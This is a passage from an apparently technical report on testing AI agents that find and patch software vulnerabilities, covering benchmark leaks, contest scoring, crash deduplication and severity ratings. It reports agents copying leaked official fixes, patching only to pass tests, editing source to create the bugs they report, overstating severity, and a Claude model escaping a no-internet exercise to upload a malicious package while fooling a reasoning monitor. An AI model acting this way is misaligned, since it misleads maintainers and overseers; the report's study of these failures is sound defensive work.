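### Agents that found the answer

Le and colleagues also describe runs in which the agent, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, obtained the official fix. In the first, the agent had web access and was working on a bug in xz, a Go package for compressed data. It read the description and found the fix in four web requests. It later cited the page where it had found the fix and reported that its own patch followed the same approach.

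For the second, the researchers deliberately left the project's history in the workspace of bluemonday, a package that removes dangerous code from web pages. According to the bug description, an earlier problem had come back. The agent searched the history for that problem, found a change with the same correction and copied it almost line for line. A human developer would have done the same, so it's hard to call this cheating, but the result is weak evidence that the agent could fix a bug nobody had fixed before.

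In the third leak, an early version of the test system gave the agent full access to a directory that held build scripts, the official fix and the developer's test. On a PHP bug, the agent listed the directory, read a settings file that pointed to the fix, and produced code identical to it. The remedy was to copy the files the agent needs to a separate place and keep the rest where only the evaluating machine can read them.

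All three patches would appear very successful in a table of results. In the main experiments, the researchers removed the project history and blocked the agent's web tools. If the agent can still run ordinary download commands, the container's network access also needs to be blocked.

The system also marked a correct patch as a failure. An agent had fixed a bug in the web framework Fiber and then, as instructed, extended an existing test to cover it. The official fix changed the same test file. When the system tried to insert the developer's test, the edits clashed, so the insertion failed and the system recorded a failed patch without running the test. The system now restores any file that the developer's test changes, then inserts the test. Clashes of this kind affected up to about 32% of cases in a complete run, and the shared-folder problem affected about 5%.

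A newly found flaw has no official fix for a patching agent to copy, but an agent that can see the pipeline's hidden inputs and tests could write a patch just to pass them, so they must be kept from the agent as an official fix would be. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* suggests that buyers of patching tools ask whether the agent had internet access or the project's history during the vendor's tests, and how the vendor counted timeouts and pipeline errors.

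### Inputs from other teams

Whoever writes a patch has usually seen the PoC, so inputs from someone else test it better. The AI Cyber Challenge had seven teams looking for the same flaws. In the final, a patch had to stop every valid input that any team had submitted for the flaw, along with the organisers' own inputs (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*).

In the semifinal, teams could submit patches only for flaws they had triggered themselves, which held back systems that were good at patching flaws but poor at finding them. Pooling the inputs solved that problem and made the test harder to pass with a narrow fix. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025), by the team that later came second, notes that pooling favours patches that address the root cause over those that filter out one crashing input.

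Patches that failed to build or to stop the inputs also lowered a team's accuracy, which reduced its whole score for that piece of software. If *r* is the share of accurate submissions, the organisers multiplied the score by

1 − (1 − *r*)^4.

A team with half its submissions wrong lost only about 6% of its score, so the rule allowed a lot of guessing. Patches that failed the functional tests didn't count against accuracy. The reasoning was that agents may not have a project's full tests, and that the project's own checks would catch such patches. A pipeline that merges patches automatically needs to be stricter.

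Stenberg's *AIxCC curl details* (2025) describes competitors trying to find faults in each other's patches. Their inputs could expose such faults, but Zhang and colleagues list a contest in which systems attack rivals' patches as an idea for the future. How well the pool of inputs tests a patch therefore depends on how thoroughly the teams searched for the original flaw. If only one team finds it and submits one input, the patch is tested against that input and whatever the organisers prepared.

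Zhang and colleagues also ran two patching agents on the contest's flaws, both with the older model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They manually reviewed the patches that built successfully, stopped the known inputs from triggering the flaws and passed the functional tests. They found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (37.7%) and 26 of the other agent's 57 (45.6%) were wrong. Some capped the iterations of an endless loop without fixing why it never ended. One stopped a crash by removing the command that freed a block of memory, which created a memory leak.

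Among the finalists, the more accurate systems tended to test against several inputs, fuzz the patched program or have a model criticise the patch. One system that fuzzed each patch for five minutes had no incorrect patches. The researchers do not attribute this to fuzzing alone, since that system also filtered strictly and patched a different mix of flaws.

### AutoPatchBench and PatchBench

Fuzzing can supply new inputs when there are no rival teams. AutoPatchBench, which Meta released in April 2025 with 136 flaws from ARVO, added two tests to the usual ones. The first fuzzes the patched program for ten minutes with the harness that originally found the flaw. The second runs the patched program and the officially fixed one on the same inputs, pauses both after the changed code returns, and compares the values in memory. A difference suggests that the patch changed the program's behaviour.

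On a simpler subset of 113 flaws, the models of the time produced a patch that built and stopped the crash in about 60% of cases. The patch also passed both extra tests in only 5–11% of cases. Security experts then examined 44 patches from one model, all of which had passed the fuzzing, and accepted five. Those five had also passed the comparison of memory values, but so had seven patches that the experts rejected.

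| | Passed the comparison | Failed the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Experts accepted | 5 | 0 |
| Experts rejected | 7 | 32 |

Ten minutes of fuzzing thus let 39 bad patches through, and the comparison caught 32 of them. The models are long out of date, so their success rates are only of historical interest, but fuzzing alone is probably still a weak test. The comparison rejected no good patches, but there were only five, so this is weak evidence that it reliably accepts them. Two correct programs can reach the same result by different steps, and a comparison of their inner workings may then wrongly reject one of them.

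*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the programs' final output instead. The work began with a result on *SEC-bench*, which checks only that the original PoC no longer works. The agent Codex, with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the benchmark's 300 patching tasks. For 92 of those tasks, the developers had fixed code outside the crash stack (the call stack in the sanitizer report). In 64% of these, the agent's patch changed a function on the crash stack and still passed.

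A patch in a different place from the developers' isn't necessarily wrong, but it can be, as an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, shows. Before running a program, mruby translates it into simpler instructions, and it is supposed to pack a function's arguments into an array if there are 15 or more. Because of a wrong number in the translator, one kind of call with 15 arguments left them unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the instructions then treated an ordinary value as the array and read outside its memory.

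The developers corrected the number in the translator, whereas the agent made the program check, at the point of the crash, that the value was an array. The check stopped the PoC, which changed part of a text, but a similar operation on an array still read outside the array's memory. If the first argument was an array, the patched program also treated it as the whole list of arguments and continued with the wrong data.

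PatchBench has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. In every task, the official fix is outside the crash stack. To make it harder for agents to reproduce a fix from memory, Shen and colleagues reintroduced each old flaw into a newer version of the project by reversing the developers' fix, and they rewrote the surrounding code. They also prepared a reference patch by hand for each task.

Testing an agent's patch begins with fuzzing the flawed program for ten minutes with a tool that stays close to the PoC's path through the code, then for another ten with an ordinary fuzzer. The first tool produced a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw and the second only four, so starting from the PoC is well worth the effort. An input counts as a variant if it crashes the flawed program but not the program with the reference patch. Inputs that crash neither program are used as harmless inputs. The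 agent's patch must prevent crashes on all the variants, give the same output as the reference patch on the harmless inputs without any new sanitizer errors, and pass the project's tests.

| Agent and model | Stopped the PoC | Stopped all variants | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
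| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

If the PoC had been the only test, GPT-5 would have scored well above Gemini 3.5 Flash, but Gemini did slightly better with all the tests counted. Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the PoC but failed another test, 41 added a check near the crash that other inputs could bypass. One agent fixed an overflow in nDPI, a program that analyses network traffic, by deleting all the code that extracts details of encrypted connections.

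Comparing outputs lowered the average success rate by 8.1 points by rejecting patches that passed the other tests. The researchers examined the 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison and found that all were wrong. Even so, about 7% of the Codex patches that passed every test left part of the cause unfixed. The 59% figure also doesn't measure how often Codex patches ordinary flaws correctly, because Shen and colleagues selected tasks in which the crash report points to the wrong place.

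### Attacking the patched program

Variant inputs come from the flawed program, so nobody has designed them to defeat a particular patch, but a real attacker can read the patch first. An old fix in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives, shows why this matters. A malicious archive could contain a file named "../escape.txt", which the library would write outside the chosen folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's full path began with the folder's path.

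The check tested whether a file's path began with the folder's path, but not whether the folder's name ended there. If the folder was /tmp/x/target, a file in /tmp/x/target_EVIL passed. The check blocked the original attack and many variations on it, but anyone who read the new line of code could have found this one. The developers fixed it more than nine years later by requiring a separator after the folder's name.

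Iranmanesh and colleagues built P2Patch to look for such gaps before accepting a patch. One agent writes an exploit for the reported flaw, and another writes a patch that blocks it. The first agent then looks for a different exploit of the same flaw in the patched code. If it succeeds, the second agent has to block the new exploit too, and the process repeats for up to four rounds. A separate program runs every exploit and decides the result. It also undoes any attempt by the first agent to weaken the product's code or by the second to alter the exploits.

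The team tested this on 101 known vulnerabilities, 60 in Java and 41 in C or C++, using Claude Haiku 4.5 for both roles. In 41 of the 101 runs (41%), the attacker got past a patch that had blocked its first exploit. It found 68 bypasses in all. In four runs, it was still finding new ones in the last round, so it would probably have found more with extra time. With three other models, the share of runs with a bypass ranged from 31% to 47%.

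The 41% is an upper limit on the share with a truly different exploit, because the referee couldn't distinguish a new route from the same route with the data encoded differently. It confirmed only that each bypass worked and wasn't a repeat of an earlier command. The distinction matters less to a defender, since a patch that can be bypassed by changing the encoding hasn't fixed the vulnerability.

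The team wrote exploits by hand and hid them from both agents to test whether the final patches were better. The official fixes blocked 324 of these exploits and failed to block 66.

| Repair method | Blocked, of exploits the official fix stops | Blocked, of exploits the official fix misses |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no exploit supplied | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| With a first exploit to block | 80.9% | 47.1% |
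| With repeated attacks as well | 84.7% | 62.5% |

These scores are averages per vulnerability, and a method scored zero where it produced no acceptable patch. Repeated attacks brought a modest gain on exploits that the official fix stops, with no change for most vulnerabilities. The gain was larger on exploits that the official fix misses, but only 40 vulnerabilities had such exploits. Repeated attacks never lowered a vulnerability's score. Supplying one exploit lowered it in one case, where the agent fixed only the path that the exploit used, while an agent without an exploit had fixed more paths.

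The full process cost $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45 for a single attempt. That is much less than the cost of an hour of a maintainer's time. But a failed attack is strong evidence for a patch only if the attacker is capable, so the record should include which model attacked, for how many rounds and with what budget.

### New flaws without a developer's test

A flaw that an agent has just found has no official fix, so there is no developer's test or reference program to check a patch against. The PoC, the revert test, the old regression tests and a fresh attack still work. Variants need more care because some may trigger a different bug. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) makes them with a fuzzer that starts from the PoC and keeps only inputs that still crash the program. Without a reference patch to sort these inputs, a variant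 that crashes the patched program could mean that the patch is incomplete or that there is a second flaw. Both are useful to know, but someone has to examine the crash to tell which it is.

The intended behaviour is the hardest part to replace. Shen and colleagues suggest running harmless inputs through the program with and without the patch and comparing the outputs. This would expose a patch that deletes a feature. It would also flag a correct patch that corrects wrong output, as the fix in mruby did, so a difference should prompt a request for an explanation rather than automatic rejection.

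Someone can also write a substitute for the developer's test. It should come from the documentation or the maintainers, and its writer should finish it before seeing the patch, or the test may just describe what the patch does. For range(), the documented rule that numbers and text can be mixed would have been enough to produce the call that the defensive patch breaks. The test needs only ordinary inputs to the feature that the patch changes, with the correct outputs, so its writer doesn't need to know anything about the flaw.

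Expert review can reveal differences between patches that automated checks miss. Wang, Basque and colleagues compared their own patching agent, Kumushi, with Codex on 178 flaws. The PoC, the test suites and the fuzzed variants showed no significant difference between the agents. Experts then compared the two agents' patches for the 144 flaws where both had passed the basic checks, without knowing which agent had written which patch. They preferred Kumushi's patch for 68 flaws and Codex's for 39, and found no difference for 37. A split this uneven would be unlikely if the two were equally good (*p* = 0.0065). The experts judged whether each patch repaired the cause or only guarded the place where the program crashed, which is a sensible question for any reviewer with limited time.

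The reviewer should also read whatever else the patch adds. In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents deliberately misleading bug reports. In 51.7% of cases, the agents wrote patches that passed the functional tests but contained a new vulnerability.

When the maintainers release their fix, the pipeline can run their new test on the candidate patch it stored. After a few dozen flaws, the results would show how often the pipeline's patches fail on the software it actually checks. Until then, it is better to record a patch as "blocks the PoC, 33 variants and four rounds of attack" than as "fixed".

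## Counting distinct flaws and rating their severity

A hundred confirmed crashes may all come from one flaw. In DARPA's altered copy of curl, lines of 100, 101 and 102 characters all overflow the 64-byte block. An agent could submit each as a separate PoC, and each would pass a re-run with a sanitizer. In the contest's final, one team's system generated over 1,200 PoCs for a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed, according to Zhang and colleagues. A pipeline therefore has to group confirmed crashes by cause before it can count flaws.

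### Ways of grouping crashes

Every method of grouping can count one flaw several times or merge several flaws into one.

| Crashes count as the same flaw if they share | Counts one flaw twice when | Merges two flaws when |
|---|---|---|
| The place where the program stopped | The flaw damages data that several functions use later | Both flaws pass bad values to the same function |
| The innermost functions on the call stack | Several callers lead to the same flaw | Both flaws end in the same few functions |
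| The route through the code | An irrelevant branch differs | The new crash follows a familiar route |
| The patch that stops them | Each patch is too narrow | One patch is too broad, or fixes several things |
| A cause identified by a human reviewer | The reviewer counts every place that needs a change | The reviewer treats a repeated mistake as one |

Crash location is the simplest of these and can be badly misleading. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. The title of one entry, an overflow in FreeRDP, places the crash at line 827 of "sanitizer_common_interceptors.inc". That file contains the sanitizer's own versions of standard functions, such as those that copy memory. Unrelated flaws that pass a bad length to one of these functions could all appear to crash there. A pipeline should skip the sanitizer's functions when it determines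 the crash location.

A stack hash is a fingerprint of the innermost *N* functions on the call stack. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees et al., 2018) illustrates the choice of *N* with a function, `format`, that damages text and passes it to `prepare`, which passes it to `output`, where the program crashes. Two other functions, `f` and `g`, both call `format`. With *N* = 3, crashes that began in `f` and `g` have the same hash and are correctly counted as one bug. With *N* = 5, the hash also includes `f` or `g`, so they are counted as two. With *N* = 2, the hash includes only `prepare` and `output`, and would merge this bug with any other that sends damaged text to `prepare`.

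No value of *N* suits every program. According to *FuzzerAid* (2022), the fuzzer Honggfuzz uses seven functions plus details of the crash location. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2023) used every address on the stack and counted 8 different crashes for one fuzzer and 264 for another on the image compressor guetzli. The second fuzzer may have found more bugs, but much of the gap probably comes from the fingerprint, which changes whenever any caller does. The paper also warns that stack hashes fail when a program overflows the stack itself, because the overflow corrupts the list of callers.

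Coverage-based grouping compares the routes that inputs take through the program. The fuzzer AFL records each jump from one block of code to another. It calls a crash unique if the crash makes a jump that no earlier crash made, or lacks a jump that all earlier crashes made, according to the survey *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018). If a program has a separate branch for inputs that begin with "a", one flaw after that branch can produce two "unique" crashes. AFL can also discard the first crash from a new flaw because earlier crashes had already made all of its jumps.

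### Nine bugs behind 57,142 crashes

Klees and colleagues measured these errors on cxxfilt, a tool that turns a compiler's encoded names for C++ functions back into readable ones. They had 57,142 inputs that crashed an old version, and developers had since fixed most of the bugs. They built 812 versions of the program, one for each relevant change to the source code, and ran every input on every version. If an input stopped crashing at one of these changes, they attributed its crash to the bug that the change fixed.

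They compiled every version with sanitizers, so that a bug would still show up if a change had only accidentally made it harmless. They also read each change that stopped a crash to check that it fixed only one bug, and split one large code import into five separate fixes. Nine fixes accounted for all but about a hundred of the inputs.

| Method | "Bugs" counted | Compared with the nine fixes |
|---|---|---|
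| AFL's coverage rule | 57,044 | About 6,300 times too many |
| Hash of the top three functions | 595 | 66 times too many |

Stack hashes are much better than coverage, but dividing the number of hashes by 66 would not give the number of bugs. One bug produced 362 different hashes, and another produced a single hash from 568 inputs. About 16% of the hashes appeared with more than one bug. The rarest bug had two crashing inputs, and both shared their hashes with other bugs, so a pipeline that kept one input per hash could have missed that bug.

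Counting "unique" crashes can also exaggerate one tool's advantage over another. AFLFast, a variant of AFL, produced far more "unique" crashes than AFL did (*p* = 10^−10), but it found only slightly more bugs per run, and that difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.066).

Cxxfilt is only one program, and Klees and colleagues leave open whether others behave the same way. Fuzzers also produce thousands of slight variations on an input, so an agent that writes a few PoCs by hand will probably inflate its count less. But an agent that benefits from a higher count can generate the variations on purpose. Fingerprint counts remain common. *FunFuzz* (2026), for example, compares fuzzers by their "unique" failures in the GCC compiler, which it counts by fingerprint. It reports 14 for its own system and nine and five for two others.

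### Grouping by patch and by cause

A pipeline can use the same idea for new flaws once it has a patch that passes its tests. It runs all the stored PoCs on the patched program and provisionally groups those that no longer work. It then patches one of the remaining flaws and repeats the process. This also helps when one flaw hides another. Zhang and colleagues explain that in the contest's version of PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, one flaw that made the program run for too long was so easy to trigger that it kept systems from reaching two others.

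If flaws are counted by patch, the count depends on how broad each patch is. The contest's version of shadowsocks-libev, a network proxy, had five overflows in one function that differed only in the line where they occurred. The organisers counted five flaws. Systems that grouped crashes by function failed to separate them, and some teams repaired all five with a single patch. Counting by patch would therefore give five flaws if the patches were narrow, or one if a single patch covered them all. Either count is defensible, but an agent paid per flaw has a reason to write narrow patches, so its own patches shouldn't decide the count.

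DARPA's organisers combined crash comparisons with patches they prepared themselves. For a flaw that nobody planted, the pipeline must wait for the maintainers' patch or have someone else write one. Even the maintainers' patch needs a quick review, since developers sometimes fix several things in one change.

Human reviewers, unlike fingerprints, can explain why two crashes have the same cause. But they need a written rule, because sensible people will disagree about cases like shadowsocks-libev. One workable rule is to count a repeated mistake once if one change to an existing shared function would fix every instance, and otherwise to count each instance separately.

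Language models can do the first round of this work. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that scans the firmware and hardware designs that check a computer's software as it starts. One of its agents merges findings that share the same underlying mistake, within and across scans. Maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown bugs, but the researchers did not remove repeats across runs from that total. Of the 64, 37 came from repeated scans of the same firmware, so the number of distinct bugs is probably lower.

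### How the contest treated duplicates

DARPA's scoring guide treats extra patches more harshly than extra PoCs. If a team submitted several working PoCs for one flaw, only the last earned points, but the others didn't count as errors. Points fell with time, so a late duplicate could slightly lower the team's score. For patches, the organisers selected the smallest set that fixed the most flaws, preferring specific patches to broad ones, and counted most of the team's other patches as inaccurate, even if they worked.

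The difference makes sense because extra PoCs help test patches, while each extra patch gives a maintainer another change to read. The same policy would suit a pipeline if the agent attaches extra PoCs to an existing claim instead of opening a new claim for each.

### The accuracy multiplier

The accuracy multiplier that penalised bad patches also covered PoCs and every other kind of submission. For each challenge it was

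AM = 1 − (1 − *r*)^4,

where *r* is the share of accurate submissions, leaving out neutral ones such as duplicate PoCs. At *r* = 0.9 the multiplier is 0.9999, at 0.5 it is 0.94, at 0.25 it is 0.68 and at 0.1 it is 0.34.

Suppose a team has ten accurate submissions on a challenge, each worth 4 points, and then adds guesses. The table shows the team's score if all the guesses are wrong, and if one in ten is right and also earns 4 points.

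| Guesses added | Score if all are wrong | Score if one in ten is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 10 | 37.5 | 42.2 |
| 30 | 27.3 | 41.2 |
| 90 | 13.8 | 43.3 |

The multiplier works well against pure junk. It doesn't deter a team whose guesses are right 10% of the time, although such a team would send a maintainer nine bad reports for every good one. The contest limited this strategy because each program had few flaws and a second PoC for the same flaw earned nothing, but an agent that searches thousands of open-source projects doesn't face that limit.

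The formula also penalises padding least at the start. The first wrong submission in this example lowers the score by less than 0.01%, so almost any guess is worth making. The organisers calculated the multiplier separately for each challenge, so if a team had no points on one, bad submissions could only reduce what it might earn there later.

The results bear this out. The table shows the four teams with the highest final scores, from figures that Zhang and colleagues compiled.

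| Team | Accuracy of PoCs | Accuracy of patches | Score lost | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 100% | 83.8% | 0.1% | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 90.3% | 79.2% | 0.3% | 219.4 |
| Theori | 61.8% | 31.7% | 7.2% | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 80.0% | 23.3% | 8.1% | 153.7 |

Without its 16.3-point penalty, Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits by about seven points and taken second place. Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy was one of the deciding factors in the contest. It did decide second place, but even a high error rate could have little effect on a team's score. More than three-quarters of Fuzzing Brain's counted patches were inaccurate, yet it lost only 8% of its score and stayed in fourth place.

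Zhang and colleagues attribute the low patch accuracy of Theori and Fuzzing Brain to bursts of invalid submissions on one or two challenges. They suspect that these teams generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. Some of the "inaccurate" patches may therefore have worked, so these rates don't reliably measure how often the two systems write bad patches.

The organisers chose a lenient formula because they wanted teams to try new techniques, and their own machines did most of the checking. Where people have to read the reports, a fixed charge for each wrong claim is better. If a correct claim earns *v* points and a wrong one costs *c*, a guess with probability *p* of being right is worth submitting only when

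*p* > *c* / (*v* + *c*).

With *v* = 4 and *c* = 1, the agent gains only from claims that are more than 20% likely to be right, no matter how many it has already submitted. The pipeline's owner can set *c* based on how much time a wrong claim wastes.

### Severity

An agent that can't inflate the number of flaws may still overstate each flaw's severity. The incentive can be large. GitHub's public programme pays 40 times as much for a critical flaw as for a low-severity one. Counts of serious flaws also attract attention, and they depend on the ratings as well as on the number of flaws. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that notable organisations published around 1,500 high- and critical-severity CVEs in June, over 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

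Most ratings use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns answers to a set of questions about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. The questions include whether the attacker needs an account, and whether the attack can reveal data, change it or make the system unavailable. Scores of 9 and above are critical, 7 to 8.9 high, 4 to 6.9 medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 low.

One or two wrong answers can change the score substantially. In CVSS 3.1, a flaw that anyone on the internet can easily exploit to read data, change it and stop the service scores 9.8. If the attacker must already have administrator rights, the score falls to 7.2. If such an attacker can only read data, it falls to 4.9. The faulty code could be the same in all three cases, and a PoC run with an administrator's password would succeed in all three.

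Mythos made errors of this kind. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Echo, a software supply chain company, took 27 published flaws that had CVE numbers and compared the model's severity ratings with those of the maintainers and independent scorers.

| Severity | Mythos | Maintainers and independent scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
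| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

The ratings differed for 14 of the 27 flaws. Mythos had overstated the severity of 13 and understated that of one, a flaw in jq, a command-line tool for processing data. Only one of the eight flaws it had rated critical kept that rating.

In Temporal Server, which coordinates long-running tasks, Mythos found that an attacker in one namespace (a separate area of the server) could control tasks in others, and rated the flaw critical. The maintainers scored it 2.3, or low. The attacker must control a namespace that already holds a privileged internal credential, and can affect only tasks they already know about. Mythos also rated a flaw in the storage system MinIO critical. An outside security firm rated it high, and MinIO settled on medium because the attacker needs an existing root token and can only read data. Both flaws were real, but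 Mythos misjudged what an attacker would need to exploit them, which is hard to tell from source code alone.

The models look much better in a larger comparison, Anthropic's dashboard from November 2026, where outside security firms gave 88.0% of 1,868 findings the same rating as Claude. But rating every finding "high" would have matched the firms 65% of the time, because most of the findings are high severity. The firms kept only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings (56%). Claude's rating was higher in 169 of the 225 cases where the two differed. If the firms saw Claude's ratings before choosing their own, that would also have raised the agreement.

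Critical ratings fared poorly in both comparisons, and they need the most checking because they are most likely to affect what people fix first. The overall figures may differ partly because of who did the rating. Anthropic notes that maintainers often apply their own rules, which Claude doesn't have when it rates a flaw. The 27 flaws are also a small group that had already received CVE numbers, and may not resemble the rest.

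Human ratings aren't a perfect standard either. In MacDonald and colleagues' study, maintainers labelled findings as security-relevant bugs or false positives. On the 56 findings that more than one person labelled, they agreed only 51% of the time, no better than chance. One reviewer gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit a bug on its own, and another to whether a required protection was missing. Half of the 26 disputed findings came from two places in the code, so duplicates inflated the number of disagreements.

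Independent scores are also becoming scarcer. According to flyingpenguin's *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry*, NIST used to add its own analysis to most CVEs, but in April 2026 it limited this work to flaws that attackers are known to exploit and flaws in software that the federal government uses or in certain critical software. For other flaws, the published rating may come only from the maintainer or the finder.

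A pipeline can at least make a rating easy to check. The agent should list what the attack requires (network access, an account, particular settings) and what it achieves, and the pipeline should calculate the score from those answers. MacDonald and colleagues' system does this, and a separate agent reconsiders each answer. The pipeline can then test some of the answers by re-running the attack, for example without a login if the agent reported that none is needed.

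### What to count

The best main figure is the number of distinct flaws that maintainers have fixed, counting each separate fix once. The agent has little control over this number, and it is close to the standard that Klees and colleagues used. However, maintainers may take months to fix a real flaw, or never fix it. Until then, the pipeline can publish a provisional count, to be checked against later fixes, and name the method used, for example "40 confirmed crashes, 12 stack hashes, 7 groups by trial patch".

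CVE numbers and published advisories are a poor way to count distinct flaws. On Anthropic's dashboard, at least four findings carry two CVE numbers each, and several advisories for FreeRDP each list the same three findings. Maintainers may also fix a flaw without publishing an advisory.

Evaluations should report false claims separately from the count of flaws. A single combined score can hide them, as the contest's multiplier did. A buyer with two engineers to read reports may prefer an agent that finds 20 flaws and makes five false claims to one that finds 25 flaws and makes 200 false claims.

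The maintainers, or someone else who knows how people use the software, should rate severity. The pipeline should keep the agent's own rating to measure how often the agent overstates severity, but shouldn't base the agent's reward on that rating. If nobody else has rated a flaw, its entry in the results can read "severity not reviewed", followed by what an attacker needs to exploit the flaw and what they gain.

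## Which checks an agent can game, and how independent they must be

An agent can influence some of these checks much more than others. It can't easily fake a sanitizer report that the pipeline produces on its own machine, but it can write that the program crashed even if it didn't. Most checks fall between these two, so a pipeline's builders need to know exactly what the agent could have influenced before they call a check independent.

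### Four questions about a check

1. Who runs the check and records the result? If the agent does, the record can be wrong even though the test is a good one.
2. Who wrote the pass condition? An agent that writes its own test may write one that passes whether or not the flaw exists.
3. What can the agent read or change? An agent that has read a hidden test can write a patch for that test alone, and one that can edit the software can create the flaw it reports.
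4. Do the checker and the agent make the same mistakes? If both misread the code in the same way, the checker will confirm a false claim without any tampering.

*Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes AI agents that were scanning the company's code and edited the source so that their exploits worked, then reported the bugs they had created. Other agents proved things that are true by definition, for example that a function for executing commands executes commands. Cloudflare now runs every PoC as a test on the original code. This catches exploits that depend on edited source, but the empty proofs still pass. To address those, Cloudflare requires the agent to state who the attacker is and which boundary the flaw crosses before it can file a finding.

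The table applies the questions to the main kinds of check, assuming a sensible set-up for each.

| Check | Who runs it | Who wrote the pass condition | What the agent can read or change | Mistakes shared with the agent | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The agent | The agent | Everything | All | No outside evidence |
| Sanitizer crash | The pipeline | The sanitizer's developers | The input, and the harness if the agent wrote it | Few | A harness that causes the crash itself |
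| Replayed evidence | The pipeline | The validator's developers | The evidence it submits | Few | An effect with some other cause than the flaw |
| Canary | The pipeline | The tester who placed it | The target, and any place the canary leaks to | Few | A canary in the wrong place |
| Patch test | The pipeline | Whoever wrote the tests | The PoC and the project's public tests | Some, if the agent also wrote the PoC | Inputs that nobody tested |
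| Second language model | The pipeline | The model, within its instructions | Any text of the agent's that the model reads | Often many | A persuasive but wrong explanation |
| Human review | The reviewer | The reviewer, or a written rule | The report | Some | Too little time to look beyond the report |

A check can be sound in one respect and still fail in another. XBOW's own code ran its check for script injection, but the check still passed three false findings because of gaps in the pass condition and the browser's set-up. In the Northwestern study, the agents neither wrote nor ran the tests, but some could read the official fix.

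An agent's text may persuade a second language model that is checking its claims. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. The monitors would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model repeatedly stated in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, which convinced the monitor that nobody was being harmed. A validator that reads an agent's argument for a vulnerability could make the same kind of error, so validators should receive the claim, the code and the pipeline's record of the run, but not the argument.

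Human reviewers can be misled in this way too, as Elastic noticed with its bug reports. Reviewers can reduce the risk by reading the record of the run before the agent's explanation of it.

### A good test with the agent's own record

Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, describe an IBM Research system that turns past patches into rules for finding similar flaws. They extracted 1,033 rules from 2,710 fixes and used them to scan 14 projects. For flaws with a working PoC, the system also writes a patch and applies the revert test, removing the patch to see whether the flaw returns. Wu and colleagues chose this test because they didn't want the model that wrote a patch to certify it.

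The system produced patches for 23 flaws in three programs, and all 23 passed. The researchers acknowledge that they took these results from the agent's own transcript of the output and did not re-run the tests. Nothing suggests that the transcripts are false, but an agent that tested the wrong copy of the program, misread the output or skipped the last step could have written the same transcript. These passes are therefore weaker evidence than the revert test normally provides.

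Eleven of the 23 flaws were in OpenAI's Python library, yet the paper's table of scanned projects lists no runtime evidence for that library. The two counts may come from different runs, but a reader can't check this without a separate record. Creating one would take little work, because the PoCs and patches already exist and a script on another machine could repeat the tests without using a model.

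### When the checker and the agent make the same mistake

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of false claims. If their misses are independent, both miss 1% of false claims. If half the misses are shared, both miss 5%. In general, if each checker misses a share *m* of false claims, and the second also misses a share *c* of those the first missed, the share that gets past both is

*m* × *c*.

*c* equals *m* when the checkers are independent and 1 when they are identical. In the earlier example of 1,000 places with 10 flaws, an independent second check raised the share of alarms that were correct from 16% to 78%. If half of the first checker's false alarms had also fooled the second, the share would have risen only to 27%.

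Engineers met this problem long before language models, in critical systems that run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and follow the majority. The calculations behind this method assumed that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

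Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 such inputs. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

One of the shared faults shows how this can happen without copying. The programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which some did by measuring the angle at one of the points. That angle is 180 degrees if the point lies between the other two, and zero if it lies at one end. More than one programmer remembered only one of these cases. As a result, one program failed on 231 inputs, including all 37 on which another failed.

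About half the faults involved two or more programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had examined by then involved programs from both universities. Every program had to pass 200 test inputs before it entered the experiment, and one possible explanation they give is that testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones. Similarly, false claims that survive a pipeline's first check are probably more convincing than average, so the second check may err more often on them than on ordinary claims. Knight and Leveson tested only one small problem, and they concluded that the usual calculation overstates the benefit of multiple versions, not that multiple versions are useless.

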